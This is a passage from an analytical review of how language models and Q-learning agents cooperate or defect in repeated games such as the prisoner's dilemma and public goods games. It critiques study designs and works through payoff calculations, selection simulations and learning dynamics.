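The models' moves count against the idea that Claude values cooperation for its own sake. Opus almost never cooperated with a partner that had just defected, so at most it values returning cooperation. Sonnet 4.5's remaining cooperation fell by nearly half between rounds nine and ten. Opus 4.6 began by defecting against copies of itself in Shi and colleagues' games, where the prompts mentioned no later round and told the model to maximise its outcome. If it valued cooperation for its own sake, it should have cooperated even then, unless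 the instruction overrode that value.

Instructions can override a model's tendency to cooperate. Affonso's sample prompt gives the rules, the history and a question, but no goal. Pal and colleagues used a prompt that defined the final reward as total points and left the number of rounds unspecified. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o cooperated in all 50 of their first-round replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 41. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", these three models never cooperated in the first round. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in all 50 replies with or without the added sentence.

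The three models that switched were reacting to a competitive-sounding phrase. The added sentence changed neither the payoffs nor the horizon, and constant defection is not a good way to collect points over many rounds from a partner that reciprocates.

Claude therefore most likely cooperates in the last round because it reciprocates by default and puts its own points first only when given an explicit goal. It is still unclear whether Claude notices that defecting in round ten would earn it more points. An experimenter could test this by asking it in that round which move earns more. If Claude answers correctly and still cooperates, it is knowingly giving up points, whereas a wrong answer would mean it has not done the reasoning.

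### Ten rounds, or at least ten

To show that a known end causes defection, an experiment has to change only what the agents know. Pal and colleagues did this by varying two words in the prompt for a prisoner's dilemma. They told the agents in one version that the interaction lasts ten rounds, and in the other that it lasts at least ten. Each of five models played against a copy of itself and against each of the other four, with the usual payoffs and the full history in view.

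When told the game would last "at least ten" rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every match but not before, while the other four models still cooperated throughout. GPT-5 scored 32 points against each of the other models, which scored 27. When it played a copy of itself, both scored 28. Cooperating in every round would have given each player 30.

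GPT-5's change of play is good evidence that it calculated from the number of rounds left, because the change came in the one round where the wording altered the best move. GPT-5 applied this calculation only to round ten. Against a partner sure to defect in that round, it would have gained 2 points by defecting in round nine as well. But the other four models cooperated to the end, so it had no reason to defect early against them, and the prompt did not identify its partner.

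The other models' failure is weaker evidence that they cannot reason about endings. Pal and colleagues asked for a single letter with no explanation, so GPT-4o and Llama could not work anything out in writing, while GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting.

In the fifteen-round matches that Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran without announcing an end, average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round. This helps rule out the idea that models simply become less cooperative late in a match, although the players could also exchange messages, which may have helped them cooperate.

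### The chance of another round

A random end allows a finer test because the experimenter can vary the continuation probability δ. An agent that calculates should respond to the size of δ, but one that reacts to the wording may change its play when the prompt first mentions an ending, and then play the same way whether the chance of ending is 1% or 50%.

Pal and colleagues ran this test by describing the outcome of the previous round and asking for the next move, 50 times for each situation. They compared a prompt that mentioned only "several rounds" with prompts that gave a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of the game ending after each round. The table shows how often the models cooperated in the situations where their play varied most, with Claude for comparison.

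| Model | Situation | "Several rounds" | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First round | 82% | 98% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | After exploiting its partner | 54% | 86% | 84% | 78% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | After mutual defection | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | After mutual defection | 0% | 34% | 34% | 60% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | After exploiting its partner | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
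| Llama 3.3 70B | After mutual defection | 56% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | After mutual defection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini cooperated less on its first move with each increase in the risk of the game ending, as theory suggests. But it gave up on cooperating sooner than the payoffs require. When δ, the chance of another round, is 0.8, cooperation is still worth trying with a one-in-seven chance of meeting grim trigger. GPT-5 changed little until δ fell to 0.5, the lowest value at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation, and then became much less willing to make peace.

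Telling Llama that the game had a 1% chance of stopping was enough to turn its forgiving strategy into something close to grim trigger, and raising the chance to 50% changed nothing further. GPT-4o also changed its strategy once the prompt gave a chance of ending, but showed no clear trend as that chance rose. GPT-4, an older model, reacted even more sharply. Pal and colleagues point out that in Akata and colleagues' supplementary tests, it defected in every round when told of any chance of ending, however small.

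Neither the wording nor the number changed how Claude Sonnet 4 played. It always cooperated unless its partner had just exploited it, a strategy known as Forgiver. Since Forgiver also cooperates after mutual defection, a partner that always defects earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. This averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation earns, in an endless match without discounting. If the match has any chance of ending each round, always defecting earns more on average because the 5 comes first. At δ = 0.99, the defector's expected total is 301 points, against 300 for cooperating. At δ = 0.5, it is 7.3 against 6, and Claude would get only 0.7. Insensitivity to the horizon therefore does little harm in long matches but leaves Claude open to exploitation in short ones. Tewolde and colleagues' models were similarly insensitive to δ.

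A model's results can also depend on the test. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after mutual cooperation in these experiments, but in Affonso's it cooperated after only 14.3% of its partners' cooperative moves and 22.2% of their defections. Affonso labeled the two moves with randomly drawn letters and sampled replies more randomly. According to one passage in his supplement, the letter for cooperation changed from round to round, which would make the history hard to follow.

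Teo compared a random end with a known one in a four-player public goods game. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each player. Each player earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes fully and 20 if no one contributes, while a lone free-rider earns 44. Grim trigger can therefore sustain full contribution if the continuation probability, δ, is at least 0.5. The random-end prompt set δ at 0.8, and the known-end prompt announced ten rounds. A 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight Qwen 2.5 contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more with the random end, depending on how randomly it sampled its replies. Smaller versions, and versions without instruction training, showed no difference.

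The larger model's response agrees with the theory, but it cannot have come from comparing the number of rounds ahead, because the random-end match was expected to last five rounds, half as long as the match with a known end. Teo concludes that the model retrieves a level of cooperation associated with the type of game. His evidence fits that view, but a model that had learned why known ends discourage cooperation would have moved in the same direction. He also tested only one value of δ.

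Teo's test of the last round is less convincing. When he told the 32B model that it was in the final round, it contributed its usual amount at all but one of the sampling settings, which he interprets as an absence of backward induction. But the printed prompt describes a ten-round game, lists the results of two rounds and then labels the third as final, so the model may well not have treated the third round as the last. The full ten-round matches are better evidence. In those, average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, whereas people in the same game cut theirs by 0.91.

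A model can also mention the horizon without reasoning correctly about it. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* reports that in a 2025 tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, Gemini models almost always mentioned how many rounds were left and defected more as the end approached, while OpenAI's models gave the horizon little attention. Pal and colleagues say the tournament varied the chance of a match ending. If matches did end at random, the expected number of remaining rounds never fell, so a model that defected more as a match went on was wrong to act as if the end was getting closer.

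### Does the first defection come earlier with practice?

The clearest sign that people are learning about a known end is that their first defection comes earlier from match to match. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same sign in five open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each society had five agents running on the same model, and every pair played a ten-round match in each of a series of episodes. The prompt stated the exact number of rounds and asked the agent to maximise its total score. It also included the moves from earlier episodes, without identifying the players, so an agent could learn from past matches even though its weights stayed fixed.

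Agents often did not follow the human pattern of cooperating for several rounds and then switching to defection. Instead, they switched back and forth or defected at random early on. Jung and colleagues conclude that the round of first defection shows unravelling less clearly in models than in people. The measure is part of the problem, because it gives the same score to an agent that defects only in round two of ten as to one that defects from round two to the end. The last round in which an agent cooperates would be a better measure for agents this erratic.

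Some societies included agents with a prompt modelled on Mao and colleagues' resilient cooperators. Among the three reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, these agents delayed the other agents' first defection by 0.6 rounds on average. Among the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, they brought it forward by 1.4 rounds. The resilient agents' own late cooperation is not evidence of how models understand endings, because their prompt told them not to defect near the end.

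The reasoning models' written thinking shows more directly how far ahead they looked. In round three of a match from a separate set of 30-round matches against fixed strategies, Qwen3-8B calculated that if its partner cooperated with probability *p*, cooperating would earn 3*p* and defecting would earn 4*p* + 1, so it defected. The arithmetic is right for a single round, but it treats *p* as fixed and leaves out how Qwen's move could affect the partner's choices in the remaining 27 rounds.

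Jung and colleagues then added one sentence, a reminder that the best move for a single round may not bring the highest total over the game. Qwen became better at telling partners apart, and the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and extortionate strategies rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. (The paper's summary table compares the 80 with a baseline of 29, but that baseline is an average over three models, two of which never received the reminder.) In the ten-round matches, Qwen cooperated more and first defected later. The reminder had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

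The reminder added no new information, since the prompt already gave the match's length and the goal. Qwen was again responding to wording, but unlike the instruction to maximise points, the reminder led it to discriminate more between its partners. Its earlier defection came at least partly from which question it was answering, and a researcher who saw only the moves could have mistaken that defection for a considered response to knowing when the match would end.

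## Does it matter who the partner is and which agents survive?

Repetition deters defection because the victim meets the defector again and can punish it. If partners change every round, another agent has to punish the defector, and that agent has to know what the defector did. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared fixed and changing partners using the same models and games, then simulated what would happen if the models that earned the most became more common.

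### The same partner or a stranger

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which was entered twice, once with reasoning and once without. They played a prisoner's dilemma (payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0), the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game. With fixed partners, every combination of models played each game three times. The prompts stated an 80% chance of another round and showed the last three rounds.

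When partners changed every round, the models saw their new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners, which can show whether a defection was a punishment or was unprovoked. The table gives average payoffs on the same scale as before, from 0 for universal defection to 1 for universal cooperation.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
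|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single games | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Fixed partner | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, own records | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

For comparison, the average was 0.80 when the models could sign contracts that attached payments to moves, and 0.70 when they could let a mediator move for them.

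A fixed partner helped in every game, but the average of 0.59 combines high scores in two games with low scores in two others, where the models gained only about a third of what cooperation offered. The high score in the trust game could also reflect exploitation. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, they earn 0 and 20, an average of 10, which is the same as when both cooperate. In the other three games, exploitation always lowers the score.

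The scoring also favours agents that cooperate early. Every match ran for 15 rounds, and Tewolde and colleagues weighted each round by the chance of reaching it. Half of the weight therefore falls on the first three rounds, and a pair that began cooperating in round eight would get little credit for it. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, which helps explain the low scores in those games.

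### Does the expected length matter?

With fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma, the chance of another round made little difference to the average score, which was 0.86 at 70%, 0.77 at 80% and 0.84 at 90%. Showing two or four past rounds instead of three also made little difference.

All three probabilities lie above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5, so cooperation was an equilibrium throughout. But the case for trying it grew much stronger as the probability rose. By the earlier comparison of grim trigger with always-defect, cooperation is worth trying if the partner is at least 43% likely to cooperate when the continuation probability is 70%, but only 11% likely when it is 90%. Agents that weighed the length of the future should therefore have cooperated more as it grew. These models seem instead to have responded to having a lasting partner, whatever the exact odds. However, the test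 covered only the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation was already high. A longer future might matter more in public goods, where there was more room to improve.

With changing partners, the trend contradicted theory. When models saw only their partners' own records, the score in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%.

### Why records did not replace a lasting partner

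In theory, strangers can cooperate fully if they can see enough of each other's past, so the low scores come from how the models used the records. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good record brought little reward.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the fuller records may have become clutter, and that the models had no agreed norm for interpreting them. Consistent with this, 58% of the models' written reasoning with changing partners mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other arrangement. He also cautions that the study compared particular designs, and that a reputation system with an explicit norm might do better.

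People cooperate much more when they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares five small open-weight models with people who played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. The people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. Among the models, Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. When partners were shuffled instead of fixed, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

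This is only weak evidence that the model is indifferent to its partner. In the shuffled version, the model was told that its opponent would change, but its actual opponent was an agent without memory, so the two versions differed in the opponent's abilities as well as in what the model was told. Cooperation was also always option "B" for blue, which the prompt listed first. A model that always picked the first option would score 100%, as Qwen did. Swapping the labels would show whether Qwen's choices had anything to do with cooperation.

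### Selection, one step at a time

To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and updated the shares 1,000 times. Each update multiplies a model's share by e raised to one tenth of the model's average payoff against the current population, then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%. This is a variant of the replicator dynamics introduced earlier.

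Selection can favour defectors at first and reciprocators later. One example is the study's prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of another round and a population that starts with equal shares of always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and always-defect. The table shows the average payoff per round, weighted by the chance of reaching each round.

| | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect | Average with equal shares |
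|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate earns | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Tit-for-tat earns | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Always-defect earns | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.80 |

Defectors do best at first because a third of their partners never retaliate. After one step, always-cooperate makes up 32.5% of the population, tit-for-tat 33.4% and always-defect 34.1%.

After 50 steps, defectors make up just over half of the population and unconditional cooperators only about 6%. The average payoff has fallen from 1.58 to about 1.3. With few unconditional cooperators left to exploit, defectors mostly meet each other or tit-for-tat players, whom they can exploit only once. Tit-for-tat players earn 2 from one another, so they start to earn more than the defectors and take over. By step 200 they are nearly the whole population and the average payoff is close to 2, so stopping the simulation at step 50 would have led to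 the wrong conclusion that selection destroys cooperation.

This recovery cannot happen in single games, because tit-for-tat never gets a second round to retaliate. A defector earns 1 point more than a cooperator, whatever the mix of partners. The defectors' share grows by about 10.5% relative to the cooperators' at every step, until everyone defects and earns 1 point.

### What selection did to the six models

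The simulation with real models showed the same pattern. With fixed partners, selection raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.99. In single games, it lowered the score from 0.07 to 0.02, and three of the four games ended in complete defection.

Tewolde attributes the decline in single games to the loss of GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated with any regularity. The other models had profited by exploiting it. Its loss ended that exploitation, but the surviving models then defected against one another.

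With fixed partners, selection mainly reduced the share of models that spoiled cooperation early. This is clearest in the public goods game. The table compares each model's payoff in the original, evenly mixed population with its payoff in the population that selection produced. Payoffs are 1 when everyone defects and 1.5 when everyone cooperates.

| Model | Evenly mixed population | After selection |
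|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.198 | 1.499 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.157 | 1.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.182 | 1.491 |
| GPT-4o | 1.136 | 1.308 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.162 | 1.290 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.163 | 1.237 |

At first the six earned almost the same, and Qwen earned slightly more than Gemini with reasoning. The lower three are the models that often defected in round one. Once most partners were agents that began by cooperating and continued to do so, these three missed the gains from mutual cooperation and earned much less than the others. As in the example, a reciprocator's payoff depends heavily on how many other reciprocators there are.

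The simulation recalculates shares from payoffs in matches that the models had already played, so no model learns anything. GPT-5.2 would defect just as often in its next first round as before. A model taken from the final population and paired with an exploiter would be no better protected than it was before selection. The result predicts what might happen if users switched to whichever model earned them most.

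The prediction of which models survive is less certain than the rise in cooperation, which appeared in all four games. The calculation compounds small differences, so a constant advantage of 0.05 points a round would turn equal shares into a ratio of about 150 to 1 after 1,000 steps. Three matches per combination do not measure differences that small very reliably.

The starting mix of agents can also affect which ones survive. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) studies repeated prisoner's dilemmas between language-model agents with different personas and finds that, without communication, a population can settle on different types depending on its starting mix. Tewolde and colleagues always started from equal shares. Selection can also be too strong for cooperators to survive. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* simulates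 finite populations in which agents follow simple strategies and copy more successful ones with some randomness. With tiny stakes, four standard strategies coexist almost by chance, but as the stakes rise, unconditional defectors invade the cooperative strategies.

The effects of selection are harder to separate from those of learning when new agents inherit advice. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better-performing half of a group survived each of ten generations and advised the newcomers on strategy. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those based on Gemini 1.5. The strategies might have drifted in these directions even without selection, as the models rewrote them. Vallinder and Hughes's study had no comparison group without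 selection to test this, but *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes one in its own design.

### Three chances of ending

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection using a fixed table of payoffs. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had the surviving agents play again after each round of selection. Their tournaments usually started with 24 agents: two copies each of ten programmed strategies, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. Every agent played every other agent for the usual payoffs. After each phase, successful types gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them.

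The prompt gave the chance of the match ending after each round, and this chance varied between tournaments. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which started with two copies each.

| Chance of ending each round | Gemini cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates | Gemini copies in phase five | GPT-4o mini copies in phase five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2 | 3 |
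| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16 | 0 |

When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, the continuation probability is 0.25. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if that probability is at least 0.5, so defecting was the right choice, and Gemini defected. GPT-4o mini cooperated more as the expected length of the game fell, and it had disappeared from the population by the third phase. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance of ending, then chose to cooperate to build trust in case the game continued.

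Its disappearance left an uncooperative population. The only other survivor was "suspicious tit-for-tat", which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Nearly every match among these survivors is mutual defection, worth 1 point a round to each player. Exploitation stopped because no victims were left. Tewolde and colleagues saw the same decline in single games, while here the matches were formally repeated but usually ended after one round.

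When matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, the makeup of the population did not change over five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium sweet spot, but rounding may explain much of it. Their rule multiplies a type's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounds to a whole number. A type with two copies has to score about 12% above the average to gain a third, and about 13% below to lose one. Rounding erases smaller advantages at each phase, so they never accumulate, whereas they compound in the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, so some of the differences between conditions could be due to chance.

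The large contrast at 75% is much harder to attribute to luck. It shows that one model's behaviour depended strongly on the expected length of a match and another's did not, at least at the extremes. Tewolde and colleagues found that the chance of continuing made no difference, but they varied it only between 70% and 90%, where cooperation was always an equilibrium. Their finding does not extend to matches that are nearly certain to end.

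### Does a model know whom it is facing?

In another tournament with a 10% chance of ending after each round, Payne and Alloui-Cros replaced most of the programmed strategies with language models, and Gemini's cooperation rate rose from 85.2% to 92.5%. They conclude that Gemini recognised opponents capable of reciprocity and adapted to them.

A simpler explanation is that Gemini met fewer defectors. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated 99.2% of the time in both tournaments. After being exploited, it cooperated 9.1% of the time instead of 3.4%, which is somewhat more forgiving but still quick to punish. An agent that follows almost the same rule will cooperate more often if its partners defect less. The prompts contained only the rules, the chance of the game ending and the moves so far, so Gemini could learn about an opponent only from the opponent's moves.

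The same caution applies to the payoff gaps that Shi and colleagues found between mixed models over ten rounds, because a model's losses can change with its partners. In the tournament of language models, Claude 3 Haiku returned to cooperation after 62.6% of the rounds in which a partner exploited it, the highest rate of any type, and still grew from four copies to five. It could forgive that often and still grow because exploitation was rare. Against the partners GPT-4o mini faced in the 75% tournament, the same forgiveness would have led to heavy losses.

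### Playing for a team

Rivalry between groups might also make agents treat their partners better. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this idea with three small models, each playing against copies of itself. In one version, six agents played repeated matches against one another. In another, they formed two teams of three, and each agent played only members of the other team. In a third, the teams stayed the same, but agents played both teammates and rivals. Agents could leave a match early and move on to the next opponent.

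| Model | Repeated play only | Against the rival team only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The combination raised cooperation for two of the models, mostly because teammates cooperated with one another. Tonini and Galke attribute this to pressure from the rival team.

But their prompts also changed the agents' goals. In the condition with only repeated play, agents were told to seek the highest personal score. In the condition with teammates and rivals, they were told to also seek the highest group score, which is the sum of their team's points. Between teammates, mutual cooperation adds 6 points to that sum, one-sided defection adds 5, and mutual defection adds 2. An agent that cares about the group score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does.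 This removes the dilemma between teammates, so the result can be explained without the presence of rivals.

First-round cooperation also rose, from 27% to 39% for Qwen and from 29% to 43% for Phi, although the prompt hid the opponent's identity in that round. The changed goal could explain this too. Two of an agent's five possible opponents were now teammates, so an unidentified opponent had a 40% chance of being one. Giving agents a shared team score without a competing team would show how much the rivalry itself contributes.

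### Gossip instead of a lasting partner

Agents without a team or a lasting partner can still warn one another. Zhu and colleagues studied this in the game described earlier, in which agents can make costly donations to strangers and no pair meets twice. Only the two agents involved see whether the donor gives. In the version with gossip, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Later donors can read these messages before deciding whether to give.

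When the prompts described a game without an end, six of the eight models never donated if they could not gossip. GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, donation rates ranged from 60% to 100%, and five models reached 94% or more. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from never donating to always donating.

When the game had a known end, most of the models that reason before answering refused to donate even with gossip, as backward induction implies. Some chat models kept donating. In the endless game, cooperation generally rose when future rewards counted for more, especially among the reasoning models. This rise fits theory better than the flat response that Tewolde and colleagues found with fixed partners.

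Gossip also limited exploitation. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never posted a message, the others helped it less and less as reports accumulated. In a harder test, two defectors praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still did better than the pair because they checked the messages against their own experience.

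The reported scores imply that each agent had only four chances to donate, so the "endless" game stopped after about eight rounds. These short runs show that gossip can start cooperation quickly, but not that the cooperation lasts. An unfair accusation might do more damage the longer it stays on the record, like a stray defection in a long match between fixed partners.

It is also unclear why gossip worked so much better here than the visible records did in CoopEval. The two studies used different games and mostly different models, and Zhu and colleagues gave future payoffs far more weight, with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.8. One of their tests suggests that judgement matters as well as information. When they replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which number meant approval. Even with that convention, several models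 cooperated less than with full messages. A past defection may be a betrayal or a deserved punishment, and the recipient can use a message to tell the next donor how to treat it.

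## Do agents that learn by trial and error end up cooperating?

The language models in the last four sections kept their weights fixed while they played. A reinforcement learner changes with every payoff it receives, so it can play very differently after many rounds. Two such learners sometimes end in mutual defection and sometimes in lasting cooperation, though some of that cooperation is a mistake. The payoffs and the discount factor influence the outcome, as theory suggests, and so does the way the learners explore.

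### A table with eight entries

Most of this research uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates. An agent that remembers only the last round has four situations to tell apart and two possible moves in each, so its table has eight entries. Each entry estimates the total discounted payoff from making that move now and the best moves afterwards. After every round, the agent corrects the entry for the move it has just made:

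new entry = old entry + α × (payoff + δ × best entry in the next situation − old entry)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the entry changes, and δ is the discount factor. The agent usually makes the move with the higher entry. Occasionally it explores by choosing a move at random, because it would otherwise never learn about moves that look bad.

Suppose A learns this way against B, which plays tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. All eight entries start at 20, and both players cooperated in the last round. In the table, DC means that A defected and B cooperated.

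| Round | Last round | This round | A's payoff | Entry that changes | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC | DC | 5 | Defect after CC | 20 + 0.5 × (5 + 18 − 20) = 21.5 |
| 2 | DC | DD | 1 | Defect after DC | 20 + 0.5 × (1 + 18 − 20) = 19.5 |
| 3 | DD | CD | 0 | Cooperate after DD | 20 + 0.5 × (0 + 18 − 20) = 19.0 |

B retaliated in round two, but A's loss lowered the table entry for A's move in that round, not the entry for the defection that provoked B. Defecting after mutual cooperation now has the highest entry in the table. That entry will fall only after A learns that the situation following such a defection is poor and then defects on a cooperating partner again.

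With enough practice, A learns this. Its entries after mutual cooperation settle at 30 for cooperating and 29.3 for defecting, a difference of less than 3%. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996), all the Q-learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat.

### Why two learners tend to defect

Sandholm and Crites's agents had more trouble when their partner was also learning, because the partner's rule kept changing. Agents with longer histories, lookup tables and longer periods of exploration did best.

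The early rounds push both learners towards defection. While B is still moving at random, A's moves don't affect B's next move. A averages 3 a round by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating, whatever happened in the round before. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that always-defect is the only policy Q-learning can settle on when both players move entirely at random.

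Once both agents' tables favour defection, an agent that tries cooperating earns 0 instead of 1, and its partner defects again in the next round. Cooperating could increase A's later rewards if it gradually changed what B learned, but A's update treats B as part of the environment and has no term for that effect. The agents in the next section account for it.

According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006), Sandholm and Crites's agents always learned to defect when they had no memory of past rounds. There is a simple argument that they had to. Once both agents have stopped changing, each faces a fixed partner, to which Q-learning finds the best reply. Agents without memory cannot punish a partner for defecting, so mutual defection is the only outcome in which each agent plays its best reply to the other.

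### Cooperation without memory

Waltman and Kaymak proved that this argument can fail. They analysed two agents that have no memory of past rounds, hardly ever explore, and have a learning rate of 1, so each agent's estimate for a move is the last payoff that move brought.

When both agents cooperate, each estimates that cooperating yields R (the payoff for mutual cooperation) and defecting yields P (the payoff for mutual defection). If either agent then tries defecting even once, a chain of moves follows that ends in mutual defection. When both defect, each estimates that defecting yields P and cooperating yields S (the payoff for cooperating while the other defects). They return to cooperation only if both try cooperating in the same round.

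The outcome therefore depends on which experiments are rarer. Under "ε-greedy" exploration, the agent experiments with a fixed probability ε. One experiment is far more likely than two at once, so the pair ends in defection whatever the payoffs. Under "Boltzmann" exploration, the agent experiments less often the worse a move looks. Leaving cooperation takes one experiment that looks worse by R − P, and leaving defection takes two that each look worse by P − S. Cooperation wins if

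R − P > 2(P − S).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, both sides equal 2, and the agents cooperate about a third of the time.

Waltman and Kaymak then ran matches of 500,000 rounds at a range of learning rates, with exploration decreasing over time. The table shows how many of 50 matches ended with both agents cooperating.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Exploration | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
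| 10, 9, 1, 0 | Boltzmann | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | ε-greedy | 48 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, 9, 2, 0 | Boltzmann | 1 | 50 | 49 | 49 |
| 10, 9, 2, 0 | ε-greedy | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 3, 0 | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the agents' incentives and the length of the match stay the same, and changing only the learning rate moves the result from nearly universal cooperation to none.

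*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how memoryless ε-greedy learners can cooperate. While both agents cooperate, their estimates of the payoff from cooperating stay high. But an agent that tries defecting gets an even higher payoff, so it starts to defect and the other soon follows. Mutual defection then lowers their estimates for defecting. Their estimates for cooperating barely change because they now seldom cooperate, so those estimates still reflect the time when both did. Before long, cooperation looks better to both agents, and they return to it at nearly the same time.

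Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The agents explore independently, but their payoffs depend on each other's moves, so their errors become correlated and they cooperate most of the time in repeated cycles. This only happens when the agents' estimates go out of date slowly, which probably explains why Waltman and Kaymak's ε-greedy agents cooperated only at low learning rates.

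These agents cannot be deterring each other, because neither can respond to what the other did. By the definition in the first section, their cooperation is a learning failure, since each could earn more by defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza also show that if an algorithm updates its estimates for all moves at the same speed, the cycles disappear and the agents learn to play only undominated strategies, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection. This change lowers the agents' joint payoff, so joint payoff is a misleading measure of how well these algorithms learn.

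### From always-defect to Pavlov

Agents that remember the last round can learn to cooperate for better reasons. Bertrand and colleagues study the strategy *Pavlov*, also called win-stay, lose-shift. Pavlov repeats its last move if that move earned T or R, and switches if it earned P or S. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and defects otherwise.

If one of two Pavlov players defects once, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after. The deviation gains T − R immediately and loses R − P one round later, so it doesn't pay if

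δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

This is stricter than the condition for grim trigger, because the punishment lasts only one round. With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is enough. If T is 4 instead of 5, the threshold is 0.5.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from always-defect to Pavlov without any exploration. Take the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. Permanent mutual defection is then worth 10, permanent mutual cooperation is worth 30, and alternating between the two is worth about 19.5 when the next round is one of mutual defection. Suppose the entries start as follows, so that defection looks better in both situations:

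| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| After mutual defection | 15 | 18 |
| After mutual cooperation | 22 | 24 |

The agents then go through three phases:

1. Both defect in every round. The entry for defecting after mutual defection drops from 18 towards its true value of 10. When it passes 15, both agents start to cooperate after mutual defection.
2. Both still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two outcomes. The entry for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 24, and once it passes 22 they cooperate there too.
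3. Both now cooperate in every round. The entry for doing so climbs from 22 towards 30, and nothing gives them a reason to change.

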